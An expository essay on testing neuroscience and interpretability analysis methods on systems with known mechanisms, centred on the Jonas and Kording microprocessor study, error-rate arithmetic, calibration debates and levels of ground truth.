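# Validating analysis methods on simulated systems with known mechanisms

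## The problem of checking an analysis method, and the microprocessor test

Neuroscientists try to explain how brains produce behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to explain how trained neural networks such as language models turn an input into an output. Both groups use analysis methods, which are procedures for turning recordings of a system, or interventions on it, into claims about how it works. A claim might be that certain neurons represent an animal's position, or that a few components in a language model copy a name from earlier in the text. Usually nobody has an independent account of the mechanism to check such a claim against.

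Several authors have therefore proposed trying a method first on a test system, a simulated or engineered system whose workings researchers already understand. The ground truth is what they know about that system independently of the method, and recovery means that the method's output matches the ground truth. Researchers would apply the method only afterwards to the target system, the brain or trained network they actually want to understand. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording demonstrated the idea in a well-known 2017 study, in which they analysed a simulated computer chip as though it were a brain.

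### Why nobody can look up the answer

An analysis of several hundred recorded neurons might indicate that a brain region adds up evidence over time before the animal makes a choice. To check this directly, a researcher would already have to know how the region works, which is what the analysis was meant to find out. A second method can be tried on the same data, but it may well give a different answer and is just as hard to check. Complex nonlinear systems are hard to understand and, as Lindsay (2022) writes in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, "easy to find stories in". Scientists expect a fact to hold up in several experiments but, Lindsay observes, tend to test their tools less explicitly. Nor can researchers validate a method by their feeling of having understood the system, since misunderstanding it can produce much the same feeling.

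Collecting more data does not obviously help. On the project page *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas writes that researchers need the data to tell whether their algorithms are useful, but need tested algorithms to tell whether the data will be useful.

Researchers can read and change every connection strength and intermediate value in a trained network, but they still have no known mechanism to check a method's answer against. In one sense these values are already a complete description of the network, as Lillicrap and Kording point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). But the description consists of millions or billions of numbers, and it is not a compact explanation of how the network recognises a dog. Judging an answer by its plausibility is a poor substitute for checking it. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites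 experiments in which two popular interpretability methods gave plausible readings of untrained networks with random connection strengths, which had not learned anything for the methods to discover.

Spike sorting, an early step in much of neuroscience, shows how a known answer helps. An electrode in brain tissue picks up brief electrical pulses, or spikes, from many neurons at once, and a spike-sorting program works out which spikes came from the same cell. *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting* (2020) compared six such programs on a simulated recording. Of the 1,921 supposed neurons in the combined output, all six programs agreed on only 139, about 7 per cent, even though a match required only half the spikes to coincide. The programs had disagreed about as much on real recordings, but there the researchers could not tell whether a neuron reported by only one program was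 a real cell that the other five had missed or an artefact. In the simulation they could check. Most of the false neurons had been reported by only one program, and no program had more than four false neurons that another program also reported. This result supports trusting agreement between programs, at least on recordings like the simulated one.

Ground truth for spike sorting is available even in living tissue, though it is scarce. A second probe in or right beside a cell gives that cell's true spike times, but *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* describes such recordings as difficult and slow to make. Each recording also typically provides true spike times for only one neuron. Developers therefore also add artificial spikes to real recordings, or simulate the whole recording. There is no comparable direct measurement for checking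 an explanation of how a brain region computes something.

### The basic tools

Both fields start with recordings. A brain recording may capture the spikes of single neurons or the local field potential, which is the pooled electrical activity of a small region. The equivalent for an artificial network is a list of activations, the numbers that its units produce for a given input. This list is complete and free of noise.

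A tuning curve plots a unit's average activity against some property of the stimulus or behaviour, for example a neuron's firing rate against the brightness of a spot of light. A clear peak suggests that the neuron has something to do with brightness, but it doesn't show whether the neuron computes brightness, supplies an input to that computation, or receives the result.

In ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with another value, and observes what changes. Neuroscientists call this lesioning. In an artificial network, the replacement may be zero, the component's average value, or its value on another input. If the behaviour fails, the component was necessary for it under the test conditions.

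Dimensionality reduction describes the activity of many units using a few underlying signals. In one version, non-negative matrix factorisation, the analyst arranges the recorded activity in a table *X* and looks for two smaller tables *W* and *H*, with no negative entries, such that *X* ≈ *WH*. One table holds the signals over time, and the other holds how strongly each unit follows each signal. The analyst chooses the number of signals.

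The remaining tools come mainly from interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats a network's computation as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a part of that graph said to carry out one behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by ablation. They disable it to see whether the behaviour disappears, and they replace everything outside it to see whether the behaviour survives. In the second test, faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole network's output.

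Single units in these networks often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward building blocks for an explanation. Many researchers look instead for features. A feature, in the usual linear treatment, is a direction in the space of activations, in other words a fixed pattern across many units, which they take to stand for one property of the input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional model that learns such directions from data. Its encoder converts a list of activations *h* into a longer list of codes *z*, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder *D* rebuilds *h* as a weighted sum of learned directions. In the standard version described by Barez and colleagues, training minimises the average of

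‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁.

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises the total size of the codes, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The formula does not measure whether the network uses the directions, so researchers have to test that separately, for instance by changing a feature's strength and observing the output.

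### The microprocessor study

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated the MOS 6502 as their organism. This 1970s processor ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches, connect. The reconstruction was good enough to simulate every transistor and wire while the chip ran real games. The behaviours were Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, each simulated for ten seconds as it started up, with nobody playing. Jonas and Kording counted a transistor switching from off to on as a spike.

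The two researchers then applied the standard analyses, and much of the output resembled findings from neuroscience. Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although the chip's known design gave them no direct role in setting it. Activity averaged over small regions of the chip had rhythms like those of brain tissue, but these were by-products of the computation. Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another signal's future, correctly indicated that the registers (small memory stores) influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic. For Pitfall, it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers. Dimensionality reduction found signals that followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. These signals are real but explain little about how the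 chip processes information.

The lesion experiment is the easiest to follow in detail. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which left the switch permanently on, and asked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first frame. For 1,565 transistors the damage made no difference. For 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for just one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

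Each of these transistors is necessary for Donkey Kong to start but not for the other two games. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that they are specific to Donkey Kong. In fact, transistors on this chip make up simple general-purpose parts, such as circuits that add two binary digits, which any program can use. When an operation breaks, only the games that need it before their first frame fail to start. The result therefore depends on which three games the experimenters chose and when they stopped each run. A fourth game might need the same transistors. A researcher who drew the corresponding conclusion about a group of neurons in a brain would have no circuit diagram to check it against.

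Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from lesions if they had been able to make the chip repeat a single operation, such as one kind of sum. Even then, as Jonas told Science News for *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, there is a vast gap between knowing that a broken transistor stops a game and understanding how that transistor helps the chip compute.

### The proposal, and how the authors judged success

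From this the pair recommended that "methods and approaches should first be sanity checked on complex man-made systems", and that these systems should violate the methods' modelling assumptions in many of the same ways as the real one. This second condition separates the proposal from ordinary practice. Developers already test new methods on synthetic data with known properties, which Lindsay calls a standard part of the work, but they often generate those data to be clean and well behaved. A method that assumes simple additive relations between signals will do well on data generated from such relations, but the designers of the 6502 did not have any such method in mind.

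The recommendation does not appear in the abstract or introduction of the preprint, *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2016), in which Jonas and Kording mostly urge humility in interpreting neural data and warn that unlimited data alone will not produce understanding. Reactions to the preprint were mixed. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski told Science News that the comparison with a brain was "provocative, but misleading". Jonas and Kording acknowledged the differences but saw little reason to expect the methods to give more meaningful results on brains.

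One weakness of the study as a model for later work is that it sets no numerical score for recovery and no pass mark. Jonas and Kording compared their results with the account of a processor that computer science students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out using registers and an arithmetic unit. They judged that the results fell well short of a satisfying understanding. Most engineers would probably agree, but that judgment is an expert opinion. They had some of the material for a score. They used Granger analysis to draw arrows between known parts of the chip, and could have counted how many were right and wrong. They also correlated the signals from dimensionality reduction with 25 known signals inside the processor, but they chose to extract six signals because that number gave the most interpretable results, and then displayed particularly interpretable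 examples. Without a score, readers cannot tell from the study which method did least badly, or whether a newer one would do better.

### Three kinds of checking

Validating an analysis method, in the sense of the microprocessor study, means applying it to a system researchers understand and checking whether it describes that system correctly. "Validation" has another common use in neuroscience, and the two are easy to mix up because both involve simulations. The INCF training lecture *Structured Validation Processes in Neural Network Simulations and Analysis* covers the two as separate topics.

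In the other use, a modeller has built a simulated network of neurons and wants to know whether it behaves like the real thing. *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations* (Gutzen, von Papen and colleagues, 2018) defines validation as comparing a model's predictions with the system of interest, within the range of uses the model is meant for. It distinguishes validation from verification, which checks whether the computer program correctly implements the model's equations, and from fitting, in which the modeller adjusts the model until its output matches the data. A model fitted to one data set needs a second one for validation. The modeller compares statistics of the spiking activity on both sides, assuming that the analysis is reliable while the model is in doubt. This is also true of the paper's worked example, where the reference is itself a simulation and a network model is compared with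 a second implementation of it on specialised hardware. Someone testing an analysis method cannot assume that the analysis is reliable. However, their test system does not need to resemble a brain to have a ground truth. The simulated 6502 only had to behave like a 6502, and it did so well enough to run the games.

Reproducing a published analysis is a different check, in which a researcher repeats the procedure, on the same data or in a fresh run, to see whether the same result comes out. This standard is already hard to meet in interpretability. Barez and colleagues report that many techniques have many settings and require heavy training, that results vary with seemingly irrelevant factors, and that papers often contain little information about reproducibility. Another position paper, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), lists reproducibility alongside two further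 requirements, that a claim be refutable and that it predict something. The lesion experiment shows why reproducibility alone is not enough. The chip is deterministic, so anyone who repeats the experiment with the same games and settings should find the same 186 transistors, and can draw the same wrong conclusion about Donkey Kong.

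## The argument for testing on a known system first

Jonas and Kording make most of the argument for their recommendation in passing, and other authors in both fields have added to it. The argument has five steps.

1. The target system offers no independent account of its mechanism, so researchers cannot check a method's output against one.
2. A test system does offer such an account, because people built it or have already worked it out.
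3. If a method fails on the test system, that is evidence that it is unreliable on the target.
4. If a method succeeds on the test system, that is evidence that it is reliable on the target.
5. Researchers should therefore disregard claims from untested methods, or at least give them less weight.

The last step contains two different conclusions, and the rest of the argument supports the milder one much better.

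### Checks on the target itself

The argument's first step is slightly too strong, because researchers can check some claims on the target system itself. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes axioms for judging whether an interpretation of a neural network is valid, and uses numerical values, written ε, to measure the interpretation's quality. The paper applies the axioms to a network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) and to another trained on 2-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of two-part conditions.

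Neuroscientists can do something similar by predicting the effect of an intervention and then carrying it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) credits the philosopher Ian Hacking with the general point that if someone stains a cell and sees the expected colour change under the microscope, they have more reason to trust both the observation and the microscope. They have even more reason if microscopes that work on different physical principles show the same thing, because different instruments are unlikely to share the same faults.

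These checks are procedures too, so they also need to be validated. *InterpBench* (2024) describes this problem for circuits. Results would be more reliable if researchers agreed on a protocol for checking a proposed circuit, but they do not know the true circuits of the models that interest them, so they cannot validate any protocol on those models. The opening step of the argument can be stated more carefully as the claim that the target offers partial checks, which themselves need checking, and this is enough for the rest of the argument.

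Test systems also let a researcher run a method many times and count how often it is wrong. A successful intervention on the target system, by comparison, supports one claim about one system. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes validating an individual hypothesis from validating an entire method, and proposes using models with known explanations to validate methods.

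### What an error rate does to a claim

Two rates matter. Sensitivity is how often a method reports a mechanism that is really there. The false positive rate is how often it reports one that is absent. To get from these to the credibility of a particular report, a researcher also needs a prior, the probability that the mechanism was there before anyone ran the analysis. Writing *p* for the prior, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a reported mechanism is real:

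*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose researchers have 100 candidate mechanisms, of which 20 are real, so the prior is 0.2. Their method has a sensitivity of 0.9, so it detects 18 of the 20. The number of mechanisms it falsely reports as real depends on its false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Real mechanisms reported | False mechanisms reported | Chance that a reported mechanism is real |
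|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 18 | 24 | 43% |
| 0.15 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 18 | 4 | 82% |

All three methods find the same 18 real mechanisms. A developer who tested only whether the methods find mechanisms that are present would rate them equally, even though most of the worst method's reports are false. A useful test therefore also has to include cases where the mechanism is absent.

The middle row also shows what happens if the error rate does not carry over to the target. If a method has a false positive rate of 0.05 on the test systems but 0.15 on the target, its users will think a reported mechanism has an 82 per cent chance of being real, when the chance is actually 60 per cent. That is a serious overestimate, though 60 per cent is still three times the prior. How far success on the test systems carries over to the target is an empirical question, and there is separate evidence on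 it.

If users of an untested method think its false positive rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.30, the average is 0.175 and a reported mechanism has a 56 per cent chance of being real. Testing the method would raise that figure to 82 per cent if the rate proved to be 0.05, or lower it to 43 per cent if it proved to be 0.30. So a claim from an untested method deserves less weight than the same claim from a method that has done well in tests, and more than one from a method that has done badly. It would deserve no weight only if the method reported absent mechanisms as often as real ones. Anyone who wants to disregard untested methods altogether needs a further reason, such as the effort of chasing false leads.

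Small tests give only rough error rates. If a method produces no false positives in 20 independent cases where the structure is absent, its true false-positive rate could be as high as almost 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent requires 59 such cases with no false positives.

The lesion experiment on the 6502 chip shows why the prior matters as well. Suppose a researcher concludes that each of the 186 transistors needed by exactly one game is specialised for that game. The false positive rate across the whole chip is only about 5 per cent, the same as for the best method in the table. But no transistor is specialised for a game, so the prior is zero and all 186 conclusions are wrong.

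### Why failure and success weigh differently

If a method works on complex systems in general, it should work on the next one it is tested on. One clear failure therefore contradicts the general claim, while one success is weaker evidence for it, because the test may have been easy or the developer may have adjusted the method until it gave the right answer. This is the usual reason for treating failures as more informative than successes.

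The reason holds only for some tests, as two made-up examples show. Suppose a method has an even chance of being reliable on the target. On an easy test system, 95 per cent of reliable methods pass, and so do 60 per cent of unreliable ones. A pass raises the method's chance of being reliable from 50 to just 61 per cent, whereas a failure lowers it to 11 per cent. A second test system is difficult in ways the target is not, so only 30 per cent of reliable methods pass, along with 5 per cent of unreliable ones. Here a pass raises the chance from 50 to 86 per cent, and a failure lowers it only to 42 per cent. Failing the difficult test is weak evidence against a method because most reliable methods fail it too.

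The microprocessor study depends on the chip being easier to analyse than a brain, and Jonas and Kording argue that in many respects it is. The chip has one type of transistor, with three terminals, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. The chip is also deterministic, has a clearer architecture and far fewer modules, and experimenters can manipulate every part of it. Jonas and Kording compare its scale and specialisation to those of the roundworm *C. elegans* rather than a mouse. If a method fails on the chip, they see little hope that it will work on a human brain.

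Even on an easy system, a method's failure does not show what went wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* gives the classic statement of this problem, due to Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. A prediction follows from a hypothesis together with background assumptions, so when it fails, logic alone does not settle which of them to give up. A defender of standard neuroscience methods could blame several choices in the microprocessor study, such as its definition of a spike or its use of only the first seconds of three games. Jonas and Kording say that dimensionality reduction missed many aspects of the chip's computation because of this narrow range of activity, and that the linear version they used cannot capture nonlinear dependencies. To show that the method is at fault, someone would have to vary these choices and find that the failure persists.

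### How strong a demand

Authors who favour testing on known systems differ in what they ask for. The least demanding version is a sanity check, in which the researcher tries a method on a familiar system before relying on it, to see whether it goes badly wrong. Passing is only weak evidence for the method, but a failure is a reason to stop and find out why. Jonas and Kording word their recommendation as a sanity check, and they also describe artificial systems as a way to understand how methods fail.

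Elsewhere Jonas and Kording come close to making success on a processor a necessary condition. They ask how anyone could expect a method to work on the brain if it can't deal with a simple processor, and they suggest using the microprocessor as "a sieve for ideas", because good ideas for understanding the brain should also help with the chip. Read literally, this would exclude a method that works well on brains but poorly on processors, and they do not show that no such method exists. They also write that people should be sceptical about generalising from processors to the brain, which fits the sanity check better than the sieve.

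Lindsay treats success as a matter of degree. She places the outcome of each test on one of four rungs:

- The analysis gives nothing, or nothing that anyone can interpret.
- It gives some intuition about the system, but nothing precise enough to act on.
- It gives an insight clear enough to guide the design of a new experiment.
- Somebody carries out that experiment, and it confirms the insight.

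She would try each method on many artificial networks, with different architectures and tasks, and record the results in a grid. A method might reach the top rung for one type of network and the bottom for another. She also wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and publish every result, including failures. *Testing our tools* (2016), a post on the linguistics blog Faculty of Language, draws a similarly moderate lesson from the microprocessor study. If a method fails where the answer is known, researchers should be wary of reading too much into its results where almost nothing is known.

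Interpretability researchers often test on known systems to compare methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends benchmarks partly because they have helped other areas of machine learning improve incrementally. A benchmark used this way ranks methods against one another and doesn't need a passing score.

The graded version fits the arithmetic best, because a measured error rate changes the weight of a claim by a definite amount rather than dividing methods into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The necessary-condition version makes more sense for methods that their developers say work on any system of a certain kind.

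### "The brain is not a chip"

The most common objection to the microprocessor study is that a method's failure on a chip is little evidence that it will fail on brains. Michael Lewicki, a specialist in neural processing at Case Western Reserve University, told Communications of the ACM that chips and brains are "not really comparable". He agreed with the paper's main point, that it is very hard to deduce what a circuit does by inspecting its components. But he added that one group's failure to understand a microprocessor doesn't show that a whole field, with decades to develop specialised tools and theories, will fail to understand the brain.

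A 2017 post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns expands on the objection. The 6502 is a general-purpose machine whose behaviour depends on the software it is running, so asking which transistors matter for Donkey Kong mixes up the levels of hardware and software. Asking which ones matter for adding, comparing or storing numbers would be more informative. Neurons are also roughly a million times slower than modern chips, so a brain has to build much more of its behaviour into its hardware. The post cites about 150 years of neurological case studies in which damage to a specific region very often removed a specific ability. If the brain were a general-purpose computer, the post argues, neurologists should have seen something like the 6502 results, and they did not. A reader commented that if a computer were simulating a neural network, removing one of its transistors could disturb every simulated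 neuron, which is more like deleting a gene from all the neurons in a brain than like removing a single cell.

This objection has some force when applied to lesions. It amounts to saying that the prior differs, because brains have many specialised parts and the chip has none. Suppose a lesion method has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05. By the formula above, in a system where half the parts are specialised, about 95 per cent of the parts it identified as specialised would be so. On the chip, every such identification would be wrong.

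Jonas and Kording anticipated the objection and list many differences between brains and processors, including the number of inputs per unit, the degree of parallelism, and the fact that brains evolved while a small team designed the chip. But they think brains share the features that caused trouble on the chip. Brains also consist of many modules that can switch their inputs and outputs, and have prominent oscillations that may act as clock signals. The lesion method would work if functions were neatly localised, but they consider that only a very rough approximation, even in the primary visual cortex, where very different cells lie side by side. They accept that destroying something as large as the game console's whole graphics chip might reveal a broad division of labour, but they don't count knowing where a function is located as understanding how the system performs it.

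This last reply is about a slightly different question, because the neurological cases are evidence that lesions can support true claims about location, whether or not location counts as an explanation. On the other methods, however, Jonas and Kording have the stronger argument. The distinction between hardware and software does not explain why the transistors' tuning to brightness was misleading, or why the Granger analysis of Pitfall missed a real influence. Critics need to show, for each method, which difference between chips and brains would make it work better on brains.

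Lindsay's general rule is that a test system only has to satisfy the assumptions built into the method. It does not have to work like a brain, even in outline. She compares this to recording from two animals of different species during the same task. Researchers would expect a useful analysis to reveal something about both, and might learn from it that the two brains solve the task differently. Similarly, they could validate a method on artificial networks and then use it to show that the brain works in some other way. The rule also excludes some tests. Neuroscientists study noise correlations, the shared random variation of neurons from one trial to the next, but most artificial networks have no randomness. Researchers would have to add noise, and the results would depend heavily on how they added it.

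If an artificial network meets all of a method's stated requirements and people still expect the method to work only on brains, Lindsay suspects they are relying on an unstated assumption. One possible assumption is that the method works only on systems shaped by evolution and by local learning rules, in which each connection changes according to nearby activity. Engineers usually train artificial networks by adjusting all the connections together to reduce an overall error. Researchers can test whether this difference matters by training networks with more brain-like rules and trying the method again.

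Her rule differs from Jonas and Kording's recommendation to use test systems that break many of the same modelling assumptions as the brain does. When a method fails on a system that satisfies its assumptions, the developer cannot blame the system. A method that succeeds there may still fail on a real brain, where some of those assumptions are false, and only a test system that breaks the same assumptions can show how badly. A linear method that failed on the chip because the chip is nonlinear has failed Jonas and Kording's kind of test but not Lindsay's, though its users should still worry because neurons are nonlinear too.

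The objection is weakest against methods advertised as general. Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019), in *The scientific case for brain simulations*, argue for building software that can simulate large networks of model neurons. It should predict both spikes and the signals that instruments would record from the same activity, from local field potentials inside the brain to EEG on the scalp. Neuroscientists could then use the simulated data to test statistical methods that estimate functional connectivity, meaning which brain areas or groups of neurons influence one another, from such pooled signals. Because they know the underlying activity in a simulation, they can check whether the estimates are right. Einevoll and colleagues hold that researchers should validate these methods on simulated data, and that any method "claimed to be generally applicable should also perform well" on them,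 even if the simulation does not match a particular brain in detail.

That inference is sound because the claim of generality already covers the simulation. A developer can avoid this conclusion by claiming less, for instance that the method works only on networks with certain properties. But then the developer has to name those properties and give some reason to think the target has them, and most users of a method don't know that much. The proposal is also limited in practice, because modellers can't produce benchmark data without knowing how neural activity gives rise to the measured signal. In 2019 they had well-established models of this for electrical and magnetic recordings but not for functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen in the brain.

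### Calibration and the experimenters' regress

Physicists have long tested instruments on known phenomena before using them on unknown ones, and philosophers of science have argued about how much this proves. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin counts calibration among the main strategies that give experimenters good reason to believe their results. To calibrate an instrument, the experimenter feeds it a surrogate signal, a known input that stands in for the unknown one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Franklin wrote with Slobodan Perovic, gives the example of a new spectrometer, an instrument that splits light into its wavelengths. Hydrogen emits a well-known pattern of wavelengths called the Balmer series. If the spectrometer reproduces this pattern, physicists have more reason to believe its results for an unfamiliar substance. If it doesn't, they have good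 reason to doubt those results. Franklin doesn't claim that calibration guarantees a correct result. Physicists combine as many of these strategies as they conveniently can and are still sometimes wrong.

The sociologist Harry Collins is more sceptical. He describes what he calls the experimenters' regress, in which scientists judge a result by whether it came from a good instrument, and judge the instrument by whether it gives correct results. When they disagree about the result, they have no independent way to decide whether the instrument works. His main example is Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves with metal bars that should ring when a wave passes. Six other experiments found nothing. The critics fed pulses of known energy into their own detectors and detected them, while Weber's analysis procedure missed pulses of this kind.

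Franklin considers this part of a reasonable case against Weber. Collins replies that calibration need not have settled the matter, since one could dispute whether the artificial pulses mimic gravitational waves. He thinks Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept the pulses. In principle Weber could even have rejected calibrations that used the gravitational pull of moving masses near the detector, because the pull of a nearby mass is not a wave from a distant source. Collins argues that something besides the calibration had to end the dispute, but he denies accusing Weber's critics of behaving irrationally.

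"The brain is not a chip" is an objection of this type. People who raise it accept that the method failed to describe the chip but deny that the chip is an adequate surrogate for the brain. Researchers can break Collins's circle on a test system because they know the right answer there without using the method. The circle returns when they move to the target and must decide whether the two systems are alike in the ways that matter.

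Franklin replies that the gravitational-wave episode was unusual. He writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the surrogate is plainly adequate in most physics experiments, and that physicists put considerable effort into establishing its adequacy where it is questionable. This is fair for a spectrometer, because light from hydrogen and light from an unknown substance are the same sort of thing and the instrument responds to both in the same way. Soler, Wieber and colleagues (2013) confined their framework in *Calibration* to relatively well-understood phenomena and instruments that are already standardised. Someone who uses a new analysis method to discover how a brain region or a language model computes has neither, and is in a position closer to Weber's than to a spectroscopist's.

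Besides calibrating, the critics tested Weber's reason for thinking the surrogate inadequate. He had suggested that real gravitational waves might produce longer pulses than expected, which his analysis procedure would detect better than theirs. The critics ran his procedure on their data and searched specifically for long pulses, and they found nothing. Lindsay's suggestion of training networks with brain-like learning rules applies the same approach to analysis methods. The approach works only if the objector names a difference, since nobody can test the bare claim that brains are special.

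Collins also describes a case where the circle was not a problem. A physicist building a type of laser had great difficulty making it work, but everyone could tell whether it was working, because a working one could vaporise concrete. The second probe provides a comparable check for spike sorting, but there is no such check for explanations of how a brain region computes.

Calibration can also go wrong if researchers stop looking for mistakes as soon as they get the answer they expect. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas did this when they measured the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, which relates its magnetism to its rotation. They stopped checking for errors once they got 1, the value their theory predicted. Other physicists repeated the measurement many times and settled on a different value. A developer who knows the mechanism of a test system can similarly keep adjusting a method until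 it finds that mechanism. Lindsay raises this danger when arguing for test systems whose mechanism nobody knows yet. A more modest precaution is to hold back some test systems until the method is final.

### Do exploratory methods need a licence?

Many analyses are meant only to suggest hypotheses, and one can argue that their methods don't need validating as long as someone tests the hypotheses afterwards. On this view, a researcher who plots the activity of a thousand neurons in two dimensions and notices a ring has a hypothesis to test, even if the plotting method has never been tested itself. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) takes roughly this position on intuition. It blames over-reliance on intuition for misleading conclusions in interpretability, but encourages researchers to use it as a starting point for clear hypotheses that an experiment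 could prove wrong.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, develop this idea for both fields. Rather than requiring a method to pass a test beforehand, they want researchers to examine each inference from its output to a claim about mechanism. They treat even the choice of what to study, whether single neurons, features or circuits, as a hypothesis that later evidence may overturn. In their account, researchers who find that a network represents some information should then ask whether the network uses it, what role the component plays, and how the components depend on one another, in that order. They may have to revise an earlier answer at any point.

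This is a good reply to anyone who would forbid untested methods, but testing them is still useful because false leads take time to follow up. In the example with 100 candidates, a method with a false positive rate of 0.30 gives researchers 42 leads, 24 of them false. A rate of 0.05 gives them 22 leads, 4 of them false, and the same 18 real mechanisms. The extra experiments may take an afternoon on an artificial network, but each one could take months on an animal, so a neuroscientist has more to gain from testing an exploratory method first.

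Following up leads also works only if the right idea is among them. Jonas and Kording agree that the right structure would be fairly easy to test once somebody had guessed it, but the set of possible models of the brain is enormous. They write that guessing and eliminating may eventually lead to the right model if the brain is simple, but may never converge if it is not. An exploratory method is valuable to the extent that it narrows this search, and researchers can measure on a known system how often it points in the right direction.

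The follow-up experiments also rely on methods that can mislead. The usual test of a hypothesis about a component is ablation, the same method that would lead a researcher to a Donkey Kong transistor. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. The bird immediately stops singing properly when experimenters suddenly silence a certain region of its brain, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream, so its effect did not show only what the region does. In artificial networks, later components can partly compensate for one that a researcher has removed, so the damage understates what that component normally contributes. The amount of compensation varies with the input. Researchers who rely on interventions to catch the mistakes of untested exploratory methods still need to know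 how often the interventions give the wrong answer.

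## What it means for a system's mechanism to be known

To measure how often a method is wrong, researchers need a test system with a known mechanism. But people can know one aspect of a system thoroughly and another hardly at all. An engineer may have the complete wiring diagram of a network but not know what it computes. A chess player may know what a chess program is for without knowing how it chooses a move. Researchers can score a method only against the facts they have about the test system, so they need to specify those facts.

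### Levels of ground truth

Jonas and Kording borrow a scheme from David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For testing analysis methods it helps to divide the physical level in two, because some methods report how parts connect and others report what state they are in. That gives four levels:

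- Wiring and parameters: which parts exist, how they connect, and how strongly.
- Latent states and their dynamics: the hidden variables behind the recorded activity, and the rule by which they change. In an artificial network, where researchers can record everything, the question at this level is which variables the activations encode.
- Algorithm: the steps that lead from input to output.
- Purpose: the problem that the steps solve.

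The 6502 chip's wiring is the list of connections between its transistors, and its state is the pattern of bits in its registers. When it adds two numbers, its algorithm is to fetch an instruction, decode it, switch on the adder and store the sum, and its purpose is arithmetic. Engineers also know how these levels connect. The adder is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors. Few other test systems are known in this much detail.

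| Test system | Wiring and parameters | Latent states | Algorithm | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data from a statistical model | Known | Known | None exists | None exists |
| Biophysical simulation of neural tissue | Known | Known | Usually unknown | Usually unknown |
| Engineered device, such as the 6502 | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Network compiled from a program | Known | Known | Known | Known |
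| Network trained to follow an algorithm | Known | Partly known | Known for familiar inputs | Known |
| Network with a planted behaviour | Known | Unknown | Unknown | Known for the planted part |
| Network with a circuit found by hand | Known | Inferred | Inferred | Known for the behaviour studied |
| Network trained only on a task | Known | Values known, meaning unknown | Unknown | Known |

### Simulated recordings

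The simplest test data come from a statistical model. To test non-negative matrix factorisation, for example, a researcher can fill in two small tables, *W* and *H*, multiply them, add random noise and give the method the result. The researcher knows every entry in both tables and can compare them with the method's answer. But the data don't come from a system that was computing something, so there is no algorithm to find. A method that recovers both tables perfectly may still be useless for discovering how a brain region makes a decision.

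Biophysical simulations start from model neurons. *Collection of Simulated Data from a Thalamocortical Network Model* (Głąbska, Chintaluri and Wójcik, 2016) provides data from a simulated column of cortex and the thalamic cells that send it input. The full model has 3,560 neurons in 14 populations, and each neuron consists of many small compartments. Głąbska and colleagues use "ground truth data" to mean access to the complete state of the system at any simulated moment. Their files contain the voltages inside the cells, the currents through the cell membranes, the spike times and the cells' shapes.

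Users can place virtual electrodes wherever they like and calculate what each one would record. The electrical potential at position **x** and time *t* is

φ(**x**, *t*) = (1 / 4πσ) Σₙ *I*ₙ(*t*) / |**x** − **x**ₙ|,

where *I*ₙ is the current through the *n*th compartment's membrane, **x**ₙ is that compartment's position and σ is the conductivity of the tissue. Some methods work backwards from electrode signals to the currents that caused them. With these data, researchers can compare such a method's answer with the true currents. Hagen, Næss and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Modeling of Neural Network Activity*, describe software that extends the calculation to electrical signals at the scalp and magnetic fields outside the head.

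Głąbska and colleagues stimulated the simulated column with either an oscillating current or a short pulse, which imitates the response to a few deflected whiskers. Nobody gave the column a task or specified what it should do with the pulse, so what it computes is not known. The data can therefore be used to test methods that locate currents or sort spikes, but not to test whether a method has found an algorithm.

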